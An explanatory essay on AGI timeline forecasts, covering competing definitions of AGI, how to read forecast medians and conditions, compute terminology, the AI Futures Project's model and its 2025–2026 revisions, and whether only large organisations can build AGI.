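# How far away AGI is, and whether only large organisations can build it

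## What counts as AGI and what an estimate of its arrival says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. It contrasts with "narrow" AI, which does one or a few things, such as playing chess. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing the term around 2007. The idea is somewhat older. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites a 1997 definition that came out of work on international security. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Several AI companies now say they intend to build it.

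People disagree about when AGI will arrive and who can build it. Estimates of its arrival range from 2027 to the middle of the century, and some people think current methods won't produce it at all. The computing power, money and staff involved may confine the work to a few very large organisations. Both disagreements are partly about what words mean, so it helps to define the terms first.

### The definitions in use

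No agreed test for AGI exists, so each group that forecasts it has written its own. The most legalistic is from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the wording that panellists saw in spring 2026. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers about two milestones: "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is about tasks, and "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which is about occupations.

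Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, based its two questions on tests that a referee could check. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An older copy of that question was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so the site now calls "weakly general" what it once called AGI. The harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A prediction market on Manifold, also titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces its criteria.

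The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the term "AGI" for precise work. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead tracks narrower milestones: the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) restated the last two in November 2026. Heads of laboratories tend to define AGI more loosely, in interviews. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg, who co-founded it, often make the news with their predicted dates. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports Hassabis's definition, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports Legg's.

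| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP panel) | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | On sale commercially; running cost at most five times that of human labour |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it |
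| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it |
| Weakly general AI | Pass a fairly modest Turing test, score 90% on a test of common-sense reading, reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, learn one hard Atari game | A single unified system |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges out to catch it; answer questions across many fields; show some general robotic ability | A single unified system |
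| AC | Do all the coding at a leading AI company as productively as its human coders would without AI | Uses 5% of the company's computing power |
| SAR | Do AI research so well that a company would rather keep it than the world's best human researchers working without AI | Uses 1% of the company's computing power |
| TED-AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare |
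| AGI (Hassabis) | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | None given |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | None given |

What counts as AGI depends largely on whom the machine has to beat. For Legg's minimal AGI it is an ordinary person, for the LEAP panel a professional better than nine in ten colleagues, and for TED-AI the best experts alive. Hassabis sets one of the highest bars. In his proposed "Einstein Test", developers train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity by itself. Definitions also differ on whether they include physical work. HLMI covers every task, including roofing and surgery, while the LEAP definition and TED-AI leave out manual work.

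The same label can mean different things in different surveys. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, "HLMI" means a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND overview drafted largely by language models under human review, at one point gives this older definition when reporting results from the AI Impacts survey. A reader who relied on it would think that AI researchers had forecast something easier than they did.

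People also change their definitions of AGI over time. Legg has recently described it as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that he and Legg publicly discussed the term differently a year before, and in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* he calls the change a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts. Whether or not that is fair to Legg, an earlier predicted date is weak evidence of faster progress if the definition has also become easier to meet.

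### The same expectations, different dates

Two forecasters can expect the same events and still give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Suppose both expect the following sequence, with dates invented for illustration. In 2028, a laboratory has an AI that can do any desk work an average person can do. In 2031, another AI matches top experts but costs fifty times their salary to run. By 2035, the running cost has fallen below five times a salary, and by 2045, robots do the remaining physical jobs more cheaply than people. A forecaster using Legg's definition of minimal AGI would say that AGI arrives in 2028, while one using HLMI would say 2045.

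Forecasts give different dates for different definitions of AGI. In a 2025 copy of Metaculus's question page, the median forecast was November 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, with about as many forecasters on each question. By July 2026, the dates in the site's list of questions were August 2028 and October 2032. Legg's forecasts are a clearer example because they come from one person. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and expects "full AGI", which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

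Forecasts also differ because forecasters have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into gains across the sector, though software spreads much faster than dynamos did. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, listed other events that people mean by "timelines", including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

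Definitions do not explain all the differences between estimates. The AI Impacts respondents put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and on FAOL by 2116, nearly seventy years later. The two should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause. It may come from the wording, or from the occupation group having first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The form of the question also affected the estimates. Respondents asked to name the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50% chance on it within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those asked to give a probability for a fixed year.

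Forecasters who give similar dates can also disagree. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, which is close to Legg's 2028. But Hassabis means the full range of human cognition, which Legg calls full AGI. By Legg's figures, that would arrive in the early 2030s, unless he too has changed his estimate since he gave them.

### Reading a median and its spread

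A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over dates. The public usually hears only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A median of 2032 is therefore very different from a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2032.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a forecast for the group's headline milestone, the Automated Coder. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, while the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. Such lopsidedness is common because little time remains for an early arrival and there is no limit on how late it could be. Within a year, Lifland and his colleagues had come to think it likely that even SAR, a harder milestone, would arrive in 2027. That is a big change of mind,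 but he had already given some probability to dates that early. Forecasters on Metaculus were about as unsure in August 2025. Their median for general AI was July 2032, and the middle half of their distribution ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

Forecasts from a group contain two separate kinds of spread, the uncertainty within each person's forecast and the differences between people's forecasts. The LEAP figures describe the median expert, whose answer falls in the middle when all the answers are ranked. Grace and colleagues instead collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047, which may not match any respondent's own view. The narrow error band around the curve reflects the number of people who answered, not how closely they agreed.

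### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Many forecast dates depend on a condition that others tend to leave out when quoting them. LEAP panellists, for example, first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then forecast the year, assuming that this does happen, and the median expert gave 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

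The 2050 figure thus leaves out the worlds in which AGI does not come this century. To put them back, multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

Without the condition, the even-odds date falls between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation gives about 2057. This is approximate because the median answers to two separate questions need not come from the same person. Still, "experts expect AGI by 2050" puts the date several years earlier than the panel did. The forecast event is also agreement among panellists, which could come later than the technology itself.

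Other conditions concern what people do. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain year if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance that a slowdown will prevent it from arriving by then. Her overall probability is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, so she considers the milestone more likely than not only if she assumes no slowdown. A deliberate pause would leave her conditional forecast untested.

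### How the field counts computation and progress

"Compute" is short for computing resources and is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Suppose a developer trains a small model with ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training compute is the computation used in the run that produces the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, which comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP here. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. The developer could produce three billion such answers with the compute used for the training run.

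Experiment compute is the computation used for trial runs and other research around the final run. If a developer tests 200 ideas, each in a trial that uses 1% of the final run's computation, the trials together use twice as much as the final run. Researchers need these trials because nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a change to the method will help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the time it takes to find this out among the bottlenecks in AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, faster coding helps less as a project runs short of experiment compute.

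Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation is needed to reach a given level of ability. If a better training method produces an equally good model with 2 × 10²² FLOP instead of 6 × 10²², efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines methods and machines in one number by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A developer with the better method and four times the training compute has twelve times the effective compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which compared computers with the brain to estimate when AI would transform the economy, used this conversion, and later models kept it. The conversion simplifies the estimate by treating better methods and more chips as interchangeable, which is only roughly true.

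The remaining two terms measure how capable the resulting models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). If two models each get 60% on different tests, the model that took the harder test gets the higher ECI, with difficulty judged from other models' results. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. A ten-point rise does not translate directly into work done, and the time horizon is an attempt to measure capability in those terms.

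The time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* describes it as how long humans take to do the hardest tasks that AIs can do. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds about four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person around three hours. The model itself may need far less time, or more. Its horizon is longer at a 50% success rate, so a figure is hard to use without its success rate.

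### Three claims about large organisations

"Only large organisations can build AGI" may mean that only they can build it first. At that point nobody yet knows how to build AGI, so the first developer has to pay for experiments as well as the training run. Some forecasts cover only well-resourced developers. In the AI Impacts survey, an individual task such as writing a hit song counted as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The resulting dates don't estimate when a start-up or a university could do the same.

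The claim that only large organisations can build AGI may also mean that nobody else will ever be able to. This is much stronger than saying that a large organisation will be first, since the first could have hundreds of imitators ten years later. Whether it does depends on how far the cost falls after the first success. Suppose the first AGI's training run costs $10 billion. If better methods and cheaper chips cut the price to a third every year, the same run costs about $41 million after five years, which many firms could afford. If the price stalls after one such cut, it stays above $3 billion. Latecomers may also skip most of the experiment compute if the recipe is leaked or published. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the recipe for a SAR trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

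The claim may instead mean that only large organisations can run AGI at scale, which depends on inference compute. The definition of TED-AI shows how having a system can differ from being able to run it at scale. A TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, but not all at once. It qualifies if it could do any tenth of those jobs using half of the country's AI computing power. If an AI only just met this requirement, all of the country's AI chips together would cover about a fifth of the work. A small company that had downloaded such a model might run a few copies of it, while the owners of the largest data centres ran millions. This could be true even if anyone could train one.

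## The view that AGI is a few years away

People who expect AGI within a few years mostly argue from trends. AI systems have improved steadily on broad measures, developers can improve them in several ways at once, and the systems now help with the research that produces their successors. If this continues for a few more years, AI could take over most AI research, and the remaining steps to AGI might then go quickly. The AI Futures Project has worked out this argument in unusual detail and has published both its forecasts and its revisions to them.

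### Why the trends point to an early date

The ECI is the broadest of the measures, since a model can't reach a high score by doing well on a single benchmark. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before then. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current level at 161 and the current pace at 15 points a year. On these figures, progress sped up in 2024 and then stayed at the new pace. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI.

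It is less clear whether progress has sped up again since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before.

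A trend can always stop. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far, which justifies extrapolating one for a few years but not for thirty.

People who hold this view have some reason to expect AGI within a few years, because progress does not depend on a single method. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa lists four things that developers have scaled up so far. They started with pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They then added training on human feedback, reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success) on tasks with many steps, and more computation while the finished model works on an answer. Kwa thinks that one or two more such discoveries could keep progress going. He also assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year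 until 2029 and that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, so effective compute, the product of the two, was growing about thirteenfold a year.

Some of these gains may run out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suspected in December 2025 that the fast progress since 2024 came largely from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly once it took most of their training compute. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues concluded that progress had sped up instead.

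The last part of the argument is that AI will help build AI. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems may have two serious limitations: they do not keep learning on the job, and they need far more data than people do. He doubts that either limitation prevents them from automating AI research. Much larger versions, trained on longer and more varied tasks, might do nearly all of that research, and the automated researchers would then find the methods that are still missing. AGI could therefore come soon even if today's methods can't produce it directly. To answer him, a critic has to show that AI research itself requires what current systems lack.

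The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, gives another reason to think AI could quickly automate AI research. He compares it to mathematics, where models went in about three years from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to, by his account, solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. He argues that in both fields a tireless worker can make many easy gains that people have left. Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, makes the same comparison in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He expects AI to automate AI research as it has automated mathematics, and predicts much faster gains within a year or two. The comparison is weakest where research needs experiments, because a training method,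 unlike a proof, usually can't be checked on paper.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model turns this argument into a simulation of a leading AI company. Its main variable is effective compute. The modellers supply projections of the company's computing power and human staff. As effective compute rises, the company's AIs automate more of its coding and get better at choosing experiments. Both speed up research, which improves algorithmic efficiency and so raises effective compute further. The limited supply of compute for experiments slows this cycle. Since nobody knows the right parameter values, the modellers run the simulation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The results form a probability distribution over dates.

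In the first stage, AIs take over coding until the company has an Automated Coder (AC). Human researchers still decide what to try.

The second stage runs from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and depends on "research taste", the skill of picking research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. With unlimited coding labour, a company can set up any experiment, but its supply of chips limits how many it can run. Better taste lets it learn more from each one. This stage is short if AIs already have good taste when the AC arrives, or if their taste improves quickly.

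In the third stage, AIs do all the research, and the model follows their progress to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and beyond. Each improvement makes the AIs better researchers but also uses up some of the easier ideas. With Eli Lifland's median settings in December 2025, the second effect was slightly stronger. If research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations the doublings got shorter, the pattern people call an intelligence explosion. In August 2026 the group began to account for the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it benefits from a better method, which made the fastest outcomes less likely.

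All later dates depend on when the AC arrives, and predicting that requires a figure for how much effective compute an AC needs. Nobody can measure this in advance, so the group estimates it in three ways, and each forecaster chooses how to weight them.

The first way is to extend METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon the group guesses an AC would have. Forecasters can disagree widely about how long that horizon is, and about whether successive doublings will come faster, as they might if AIs eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. In December 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that an AC would arrive in 2034 if each doubling took as long as the last, and five years earlier with his preferred curve.

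The second way, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A curve in the model gives the share of coding tasks that AIs can do at each level of effective compute. Current uplift shows where companies are on this curve, and how fast uplift is growing helps to show how steeply the curve rises. Together with an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, these determine the level of effective compute at which AIs can do all of them.

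The third way uses revenue. The group fits a curve relating the leading developer's annualised revenue to its ECI score, guesses how much a company with an AC would earn, and finds the corresponding score. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected a slowdown and so assumed five- to sevenfold growth.

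### The uplift calculation

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also give a version of the uplift method that fits on a few lines. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x in August 2026, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20x when the AC arrives:

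- excess now: 2 − 1 = 1
- excess needed: 20 − 1 = 19
- doublings needed: log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25
- time needed: 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028.

The 2x is a compromise between sources that disagree. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement Kokotajlo respects, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research as a whole, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher.

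The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x between two models released about seven months apart. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings of two months each. The second model, Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. Two figures are not much data for a trend, and they were measured differently. The first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey.

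The full model's median uplift at AC is 32x. The group uses 20x here because the full model does not account for AIs doing some coding less efficiently than people. The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the date.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | Spring 2030 |
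| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | Early 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |

The date depends little on present uplift. If uplift is now 1.04x rather than 2x, AI adds a twenty-fifth as much, but the AC comes only two years later. The date depends far more on the assumption of exponential growth. Kokotajlo's figures imply that uplift rose by 0.5 in the five months before August. If it kept rising by 0.5 every five months, it would take fifteen years to reach 20x.

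Kokotajlo's overall median for the AC was November 2027, half a year earlier than the simple calculation, partly because the doublings in the full model get shorter as AIs approach the point where they can do all coding tasks. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They disagreed much more about how late the AC might arrive. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland had set his dates later than the model's because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and AI companies might run short of training data.

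### How the group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI, by which they mean TED-AI, will arrive. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and had come down to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2038 at the start of 2024.

In April 2025 they co-wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it predicted gradually better AI agents through 2026, coding agents that substantially speed up AI research in 2027, human-level AI by the middle of that year and superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Newspapers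 that compared the scenario's 2027 with the group's later medians therefore exaggerated how much the group had pushed back its forecast.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (TED-AI) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
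| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

When the AI Futures Project replaced its old model in December 2025, its forecast date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because of corrections to the model rather than disappointing results from AI. In the group's breakdown of the five-year shift, two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and had overestimated how much half-capable AIs help, partly because of a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added a year. Including experiment compute, which the old model had left out, added another, and new estimates of other parameters added the last.

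In April 2026 the dates moved earlier because of new evidence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Anthropic's coding tool had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

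The August update brought a smaller shift and introduced the uplift and revenue methods. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for all three methods without first working out what dates they would give, and was struck that the dates nearly coincided. The group also decided that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, it had been unclear whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing development.

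Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects AGI later than Kokotajlo does. He defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He is most uncertain about what happens when a company has far more AI talent than computing power for experiments, and thinks progress could either speed up sharply or stall.

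### Comparing AI 2027 with events

The scenario included many numbers, which its authors later checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how fast each measure had moved with the scenario, and concluded in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in, and in August gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would arrive in mid-2027.

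The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. The group also found little sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026. The group said its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey it used.

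AI's contribution to AI research, the measure that matters most to the argument, was also far below what the scenario predicted. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, noted that the group's own estimate put this contribution, or uplift, at only 17% of the predicted level, while the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading developers' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is evidence that AI is useful to customers, but it does not show that AI was speeding up research. The group attributed the shortfall largely to having overestimated uplift at the scenario's starting point.

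### The November 2026 revision

In November, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had raised the overall pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. They put this AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

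All the forecasters in the group now expect an SAR in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, both on the condition that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Several quick methods gave similar dates:

- A straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste gave an SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the parameters.
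- The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, extended forward, gave late 2027.
- Growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.
- The full model, keeping only simulations that matched the 1.7x speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, because the recent rise then looked less steep.

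Most of the methods start from data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

Others who take short timelines seriously thought that the group had gone too far. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and said that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought that forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal progress. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR's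 findings came from AI research at an AI company and cannot show how quickly an automated researcher would master fields where data are hard to collect. His objection applies to the 35–65% forecast, not to the SAR date.

### What the laboratories predict

Company leaders have been predicting short timelines for longer. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said AGI would arrive within five years. Their more specific dates refer to different things.

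Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the earliest date. He prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. Anthropic predicted it by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but calls the prediction imprecise and argues that it is unlikely to come true. Amodei's milestone is close to TED-AI, so his date is at the early edge of even the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

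OpenAI has a narrower target, which is to have an AI researcher that can advance work on deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) by March 2028. Such a system would be closer to an SAR than to AGI, and the target does not require it to beat the best human researchers. The target is also a goal for the company's own work and does not give a probability of success.

Hassabis's estimate of 2028 or 2029 is for AGI with the full range of human cognition, while Legg's even odds by 2028 are for minimal AGI, his easier standard. The AI Futures Project notes that since 2001, well before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg has given even odds of human-level AGI by 2028, although his wording has changed.

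### Whether interest explains the short dates

AI companies need investors to believe that their products will soon be enormously valuable, and short timelines also help them recruit staff. Their leaders therefore have a motive to predict early dates for AGI whether or not they believe them. People who join these companies probably already expected AGI soon.

The AI Futures Project accepts part of this. In April 2026 it said it gave only modest weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research soon, because many other researchers expect it later. But if nobody at these companies thought an AC by 2029 was possible, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence for it. The company researchers also say the same things in private, where they have less commercial motive to say them.

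Financial interest doesn't explain why people outside the companies give similar dates. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and uses his forecasts to argue for a pause in development, which would hardly help OpenAI's business. He isn't disinterested, though, because campaigners for a pause have their own reason to think that little time is left. Discounting forecasts because the forecasters may be biased can also be a mistake. In 2021, Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI and AI safety were biased towards them. The following year, models did far better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than he had expected, and he moved his median forecast from 2060 to about 2050.

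A harder problem is that the independent forecasts use the companies' data. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but reply that a constant bias would not create a rising trend. If staff always reported three times the true excess, for example, the starting level would be wrong but the doubling time would be unaffected. This holds only if the bias is constant, and staff may well grow more enthusiastic with each new model. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders have to trust METR's reading of material they cannot see.

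### Parameters chosen by judgement

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Its makers say that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. A forecaster who already expects AGI in 2028 could therefore unintentionally choose reasonable-looking values that produce that date. Kwa found that, in the time-horizon method, changing only the parameter that governs whether successive doublings get easier could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

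In August the group conceded that it might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values. A similar bias could explain the coincidence that impressed Kokotajlo. One person supplied the guesses for all three methods, and his settled picture of the next few years could have made the results agree even though he did not do the calculations.

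One way to test the objection is to build a simpler model and see whether the early date survives. Kwa's has eight parameters and does without the time horizon. Its core is three relations:

- R = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ
- rate of change of S = R × S^(1 − β)
- f = a logistic (S-shaped) function of log(C × S)

R is research output, L human labour, C computing power, S algorithmic efficiency, and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the labour on each one doubles at f = 50% and is a hundred times greater at 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, while β sets how much harder further improvements become as efficiency rises. More effective compute (C × S) raises f, which speeds up research and raises S again.

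Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the research and that plentiful AI labour on one task cannot make up for a shortage of human labour on another. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in the middle or second half of 2032. That date depends most on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Both parameters have to be near the pessimistic end of his ranges to push the date beyond 2036. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

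Kwa's result makes it unlikely that the early dates come from the complexity of the AI Futures Model. It gives less support to the guessed inputs, because he took his values partly from other timeline models and partly from asking around, and spent about fifteen hours on the work. He also doubts that anyone can test such a model against the past, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Two older models give the early dates some support by a different method, estimating the computation AGI needs by comparison with the human brain. With recent data, Tom Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project, and Epoch AI's gives 2034.

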